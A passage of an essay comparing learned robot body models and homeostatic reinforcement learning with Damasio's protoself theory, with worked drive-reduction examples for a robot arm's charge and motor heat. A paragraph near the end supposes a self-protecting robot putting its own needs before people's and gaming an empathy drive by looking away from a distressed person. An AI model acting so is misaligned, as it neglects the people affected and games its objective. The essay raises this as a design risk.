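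Krauss and Maier's design also accounts for the body's needs. The system receives signals about its own condition and compares them with preferred values, so a robot with a full battery, for instance, has no reason to keep charging. One part of the network represents the system's internal state and another represents the world. In their version of core consciousness, training rewards the network for recovering an image of the self within its model of the world. They interpret this training signal as a "feeling" and as a way to express the desire to exist.

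Their design is a much better candidate than a shape model because it includes the body's condition, a standard for judging that condition and a connection between self and world. Researchers could also inspect every part of it, which they can't do with a living brain. Krauss and Maier accept that such a system might merely mimic consciousness, and they found no machine-learning model at the time that matched extended consciousness, the highest level.

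Their account of the protoself is less convincing. They describe it as a "mere processing chain" that reacts to stimuli like an automaton. By that definition, an automatic door would have a protoself. Damasio's protoself is a set of maps of the organism, and a system can react without one. Their design could avoid this problem if the protoself were the part that represents the system's condition.

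The training signal is a more serious problem because it measures how accurately the network recovers an image of itself, which doesn't require a desire to exist. A robot that correctly represented itself running out of power would score well even if it did nothing to recharge. Comparing the robot's state with preferred values is a better source of valence, because a low battery would count as bad however accurately the robot represented it. Training software also usually calculates the training signal only while the network is learning, whereas Damasio holds that primordial feelings continue whenever a person is awake.

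Singer and Damasio treat the mingling of neural and bodily signals as part of what a homeostatic feeling is, so a functionalist can't answer the objection from physical process on Damasio's terms. A functionalist could still reply that mingling matters only for what it does, such as making signals continuous and sensitive to many chemicals at once, and that a machine could do this in another way. The existing evidence doesn't show which view is right. Both views count against treating a model of the body's shape as a self, because even a functionalist would require signals about the body's condition and values for judging them.

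### Matches by layer and standard

The table applies to the learned body models that researchers have built, without the additions suggested above.

| Part of Damasio's theory | Content | Role | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoself: interior maps | No match; the models omit heat, charge and wear | No match; the models don't help to regulate an interior | No match |
| Protoself: schema of head, trunk and limbs | Substantial match in layout, occupied space and posture | Partial match; the models guide movement but have no tie to life regulation | Different materials; loose similarity to signalling in myelinated nerves |
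| Protoself: sensory portals | Slight match; closest in the legged robot, whose camera moves with its body | Slight match; the models don't separate movements of the camera from those of the body | No match |
| Core self | Fragments; some software represents an object or a change in the body, but not that one caused the other | No match; nothing corresponds to a feeling of knowing the object | No match |
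| Autobiographical self | Slight match; old weights and readings, but no ordered memories of events | Slight match; past data improve predictions, and planning covers possible movements | No match |

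## Giving a robot an interior to map

To have anything like an interior map, a robot arm with a learned shape model would need sensors that measure its own condition, a target range for each reading, and a controller to keep the readings within range. A thermometer and a safety cut-out already do this in a simple way. Damasio has argued for a bigger change, starting with the robot's materials.

He and Kingson Man set out the proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019). Intelligent machines normally pursue their designers' goals. Man and Damasio want machines that also aim to preserve themselves, through a process resembling homeostasis, and they think this process could motivate a machine somewhat as feelings motivate an animal. They propose using soft materials with sensors throughout, which would make the robots deliberately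 vulnerable, whereas engineers usually protect robots by making them tougher.

Soft materials can provide more information about their own condition than rigid ones. An aluminium link hardly changes under load until it bends permanently, but a silicone skin stretches, dents and tears gradually, and sensors inside it can track the damage as it develops.

The same sensors could serve either a shape model or an interior map. Suppose a robot finger's skin tears when it stretches by more than 60%. In a shape model, the stretch is used only to calculate the fingertip's position, so a reading of 55% is no worse than one of 10%. In an interior map, 55% would count as close to injury, and the controller would loosen the finger's grip.

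Softness isn't strictly necessary for this, since a rigid motor can overheat, and it isn't sufficient either. The soft lattice wrist adapted to cuts and burns only so that it could estimate forces correctly again, and did nothing to protect its tubes. Damasio's emphasis is on vulnerability, which he also said robots would need in order to become more human-like, in a lecture reported in HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*

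### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small part of this idea in software. They compare the task to telling cups of coffee from cups of beer while having to drink some of them to stay suitably alert.

Their neural network classified images of handwritten digits. A network's learning rate sets how much each example changes its weights, and in this experiment the digits could alter that rate. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered it and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. About once every 100 images, the network could accept or reject a digit's effect:

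1. The network classifies the digit, for example as a 7, which would raise the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055.
2. The software simulates training the network on its most recent images at each of the two rates.
3. If the higher rate gives better accuracy, the network "ingests" the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise, it rejects the digit and keeps the old rate.

The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After one swap, every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and every image of a 9 counted as a 0, so their effects on the learning rate also switched. They compared this network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, running each 20 times.

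Without swaps, the constant learning rate worked best. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 digits, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The results were similar with images of clothing. When calm and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly in the unstable periods but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it somewhat less accurate in the calm ones.

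This is good evidence that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels change quickly, but weak evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues say that a network that misidentifies a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on itself. But in their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the network's classification. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, ingesting the digit raises the learning rate, just as the network predicted. A mistake therefore changes only whether the network tries a higher or lower rate. Software that tried both on recent data, without ingesting digits, might do as well. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare their method with standard ones, such as Adam, that adjust the size of each update automatically.

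A learning rate is also a very limited interior, but the network's later decisions depend on it, which is one property that Damasio's theory calls for. Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems in which designers chose an arbitrary value, labelled it "homeostatic" and instructed the system to keep it within a range. If the value left the range, the system worked as well as before.

Heat could play a similar part in a physical robot. Many computers slow their processors when they get too hot. A robot whose planner ran on such a computer would compare fewer postures per second as it heated up, so it would get worse at finding a way to cool down.

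### Need as a distance from set points

A robot with two needs has to compare them, and degrees of temperature and percentages of charge have no common unit. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a solution for animals. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points:

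D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the animal's internal state, h₁ is the current value of one internal variable, such as blood glucose, and h₁* is that variable's set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K),

where K is the change that the outcome causes in the internal state. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it moves glucose towards its set point. The same food can be punishing if it moves glucose past the set point.

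The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and makes one strong need reduce the value of satisfying another. The drive is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance when m = n = 2. They give the condition as m = n = 1, which is correct only for a single variable. With two or more, the formula then adds up the separate deviations.

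Suppose a robot arm should have a battery charge of at least 80% and an elbow motor no hotter than 50°C. Let c be the missing charge in steps of 10 percentage points and t the excess temperature in steps of 10°C. With n = 4 and m = 2,

D = √(c⁴ + t⁴).

At 50% charge and 70°C, c is 3 and t is 2, so D = √(81 + 16) = 9.85. If the arm charges to 60%, D falls to √(16 + 16) = 5.66, and the reward is 4.19. The table compares charging with cooling the motor by 10°C and repeats the calculation for a hotter motor.

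| Starting state | Drive | Reward for 10 more points of charge | Reward for cooling by 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% charge, 70°C | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 50% charge, 90°C | 18.36 | 1.87 | 5.63 |

The arm should charge first when its motor is at 70°C, but cool down first at 90°C. For the same battery state, 10 points of charge are worth less than half as much at the higher temperature.

These values depend on design choices. If one step of temperature were 20°C instead of 10°C, charging would matter more. The original formula also treats deviations in both directions as equally bad, which suits body temperature but not a motor, since a cool motor needs no correction. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the set points and the values of n and m in animals. In a robot, an engineer would choose them, unless the robot could learn from its own breakdowns which temperatures were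 harmful.

Researchers still use this approach. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several rewards based on internal variables and found that rewarding a reduction in drive worked best. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) proposes the approach as a framework for how living things regulate themselves through behaviour.

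But if reward is defined as a reduction in drive, the controller may have no reason to avoid overheating. If the motor warms from 70°C to 90°C and cools down again, with the charge unchanged, the controller loses 8.51 and then gains it back, for the same total of zero as if the motor had never overheated. Keramati and Gutkin prove that making later rewards count for less solves this problem. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is −8.51 + 0.9 × 8.51 = −0.85, so the controller does better by avoiding the overheating.

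An agent also has to learn which actions are harmful without destroying itself. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and moved one unit at a time. Over 1,500 steps, none was more than 61 units away. They conclude that animals could learn to avoid extreme states without ever visiting them. But if a robot's motor failed at 50 units, at least one of those agents would have ruined it, so it would be safer for the robot to predict how much heat a movement will produce before making it.

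### How a shape model could predict heat and energy use

In one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent predicts the outcome of an action and calculates the reward from that prediction. A robot's body model could help make the prediction.

The elbow motor of the imaginary arm has to hold up the forearm, a uniform tube 20 cm long. The torque it needs is the forearm's weight times r, the horizontal distance from the elbow to the forearm's centre of mass. The current through the motor is roughly proportional to the torque, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. So

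heat ∝ r².

A motor holding a load in place does no mechanical work, so nearly all the energy it uses becomes heat, and its energy use also rises with r².

With the forearm pointing straight forward, r is 10 cm. With the forearm raised 60° above horizontal, r is 10 cos 60° = 5 cm, so the motor produces a quarter of the heat. Suppose the robot has learned from its thermometer that holding the forearm straight forward for five minutes warms the motor by 20°C. Ignoring heat loss, it can predict that the raised posture would warm the motor by 5°C in the same time, without trying it.

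The drive formula turns these predictions into preferences. Starting from 50% charge and 70°C, and ignoring the small loss of charge:

- With the forearm straight forward, the motor reaches 90°C and the drive rises from 9.85 to 18.36, a reward of −8.51.
- With the forearm raised, the motor reaches 75°C and the drive rises to √(3⁴ + 2.5⁴) = 10.96, a reward of −1.11.

If people assign a reward of 5 to a five-minute task, the controller will do it in the raised posture, because 5 − 1.11 is positive, but not with the forearm straight forward.

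The shape model becomes more useful after damage. Suppose something bends the forearm upwards by 45 degrees at its midpoint. With the elbow at the angle that used to point the forearm straight forward, the retrained model gives

r = (5 + 10 + 5 cos 45°) / 2 = 9.27 cm.

The predicted rise is 20 × (9.27/10)² = 17.2°C instead of 20°C, so this bend makes the motor's work slightly easier, although it may spoil the arm's reach. A downward bend would have the opposite effect in the raised posture. There,

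r = (5 cos 60° + 10 cos 60° + 5 cos 15°) / 2 = 6.16 cm,

and the motor would warm by 7.6°C instead of 5°C.

The published shape models can't make these predictions by themselves because they leave out weight. The example works because the forearm's mass is spread evenly, but a gripper at the tip would shift the centre of mass while barely changing the shape. The robot would have to learn each part's weight, perhaps from motor current.

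An outdated body model would also make the robot misjudge rewards. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable assumes that the animal's predictions are correct on average. They attribute the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories, to animals overestimating how much it will reduce their hunger. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, which they could not taste. After the downward bend, a robot with its old shape model would make a similar mistake by expecting the raised posture to warm the motor by 5°C, and would choose that posture too readily.

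An unexpected 2.6°C of warming is evidence that the arm's shape may have changed, although a warm room or a worn bearing could cause it too. Readings from the interior could therefore help to correct the model of the frame, and vice versa.

Combining the two maps would also let the software locate a hot motor in space, so it could turn the motor towards a fan or keep it away from someone's hand. This would be closer to the integrated set of maps in Damasio's definition of the protoself than a battery gauge and a shape model running separately on the same computer.

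### Robots and simulated agents with internal variables

Robots already monitor some of their internal variables. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release from August 2026, they usually respond to low batteries, overheating motors and damaged parts by fixed rules. The release describes interoceptive AI, a framework that Sungwoo Lee, Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In this framework, internal variables also affect what an agent learns and which information it prioritizes. For example, a charging station should matter more to a robot when its battery is nearly empty.

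EVAAA is a three-dimensional virtual world for testing agents that have to keep four variables within safe ranges: satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. Each agent receives visual, smell, temperature and collision signals while it deals with obstacles, predators and changes between day and night. Training has four levels of increasing difficulty, and separate tests present new situations. In one test, the agent has to weigh the benefit of a resource against the risk of damage.

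A damaged robot would face a similar trade-off. AlphaGalileo gives the example of a robot that learns to put less stress on a damaged part and to avoid routes where it has had collisions. This use is only proposed, and the damage in EVAAA is simulated.

Physical robots can have simulated interiors too. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has three simulated needs: thirst, hunger and curiosity. Software updates a variable for each need over time and compares it with a set point. The robot then makes a two-syllable sound for its most urgent need, and a person has to work out whether to offer a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear.

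Reachy's hunger has a set point and affects its behaviour, so it works partly like an interior variable. But it doesn't measure anything in the robot's body. Reachy's motors and battery are in the same condition whether or not anyone offers it a cookie. Man and colleagues' criticism of arbitrary values applies here, though the Reachy study was about communication and didn't need a real deficit. Battery charge is a better candidate, because a robot stops working when it runs out.

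*Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2024) treats temperature as an internal variable. It presents an artificial agent, modelled on desert lizards, that regulates its internal temperature by moving to places with suitable conditions. A lizard does this by moving its whole body, so it can manage without a detailed map of its limbs. The robot arm can't move to another place and would have to choose among postures, so a shape model would help it much more.

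Some agents have both kinds of information. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes agents that receive exteroceptive, proprioceptive and interoceptive signals, and are rewarded for homeostasis and penalized for movement. A simple reward for capturing food did not make them regulate themselves. An agent can receive joint readings, though, without learning a body model that can predict postures the body has never taken.

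None of the robots described so far combines a learned model of its own shape with regulation of its own heat or charge. The recovery method that profiles gaits accounts for energy use without modeling the body. The silhouette-trained arm has a body model but doesn't measure its remaining energy. The parts needed for a combined system are ordinary, and the calculation for the bent forearm suggests how they could work together. Learning the effects of heat, wear and load accurately enough is probably the harder engineering problem, because they change over months as well as from one movement to the next.

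A robot that protects itself could put its own needs before people's. Lee and colleagues point out that self-regulation can serve an assigned task, as when a planetary rover pauses because its battery is too low to finish the mission safely. To address the risk, Man and Damasio propose giving machines more feelings, including empathy, so that they understand the interests of others. Empathy would not be enough if it only added a person's distress to the robot's own drive, because the robot could reduce that drive by turning its camera away from the person.

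### Does an interior map require living tissue?

Lee and colleagues caution that regulating internal states is not evidence of consciousness. They regard interoception in a machine as a computational mechanism for learning and behaviour, and note that existing robots monitor their battery charge and temperature, yet no one concludes that the robots experience either.

Damasio is more willing to consider consciousness in a vulnerable machine, though of a kind unlike ours. In his September 2026 interview with Nautilus, he agreed that existing robots are vulnerable in that somebody can disconnect them or destroy them with an axe. But he said a human body is born, grows, declines and dies, whereas a robot has on and off switches that "are always going to work the same way". Asked whether engineers could program a robot to be vulnerable to decay, he said they could, but that "nobody knows enough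 about robots".

Robots also decay, because batteries lose capacity and gears wear out. A clearer difference from living bodies is that many of a robot's failures are reversible. A robot arm with a flat battery works again when somebody charges it, but food can't revive a person who has starved to death. Engineers could reduce this difference by storing everything the robot had learned in memory that needs constant power, so that a flat battery would erase it permanently unless somebody had kept a copy.

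Damasio also thinks the parts of the body matter. In Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary*, he describes homeostasis as governing everything living cells do, whether they live alone or form part of an organ. A liver cell maintains its own chemistry while the liver helps regulate the body's glucose. The copper in a motor, by contrast, does nothing to keep itself cool, so a robot's controller regulates parts that have no needs of their own.

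This difference between animals and robots doesn't rule out an interior map in a robot. A robot that maps variables it regulates should match the protoself in content and in much of its role, even without feeling. It would still fail the test of physical process, because Singer and Damasio say that interoceptive nerves mingle with the body they measure, and the robot's sensors would not.

The harder disagreement is about whether having the map would feel like anything to the robot. Regulation alone seems too weak a condition, since a refrigerator regulates its temperature and few people think it feels anything. Anyone who bases feeling on regulated variables therefore has to say what else the system must do with them. It might have to combine several needs, learn from them, or relate them to a model of the whole body.

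Anyone who claims that living tissue is necessary has to say which property of the tissue matters. Singer and Damasio emphasise continuous, graded signals and direct contact with the body's chemistry. When they discuss AI, some of their reasons are practical. They say that digital systems can sometimes imitate analogue signalling, but that this takes a lot of computation. They also consider memristive devices, electronic components that retain a trace of earlier signals, a promising way to imitate some of what neurons do. A machine without living cells might eventually meet the requirement if graded signals are what matters, but better electronics won't be enough if the signals must come from cells that keep themselves alive.

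Researchers could build these properties into robots one at a time and compare how the robots behaved. A robot with graded signals might regulate its temperature more smoothly, and one that could permanently lose its memory might learn to take fewer risks. But both sides could accept such results and still disagree about whether the robots feel anything, because they have no agreed way to detect feeling in a machine.
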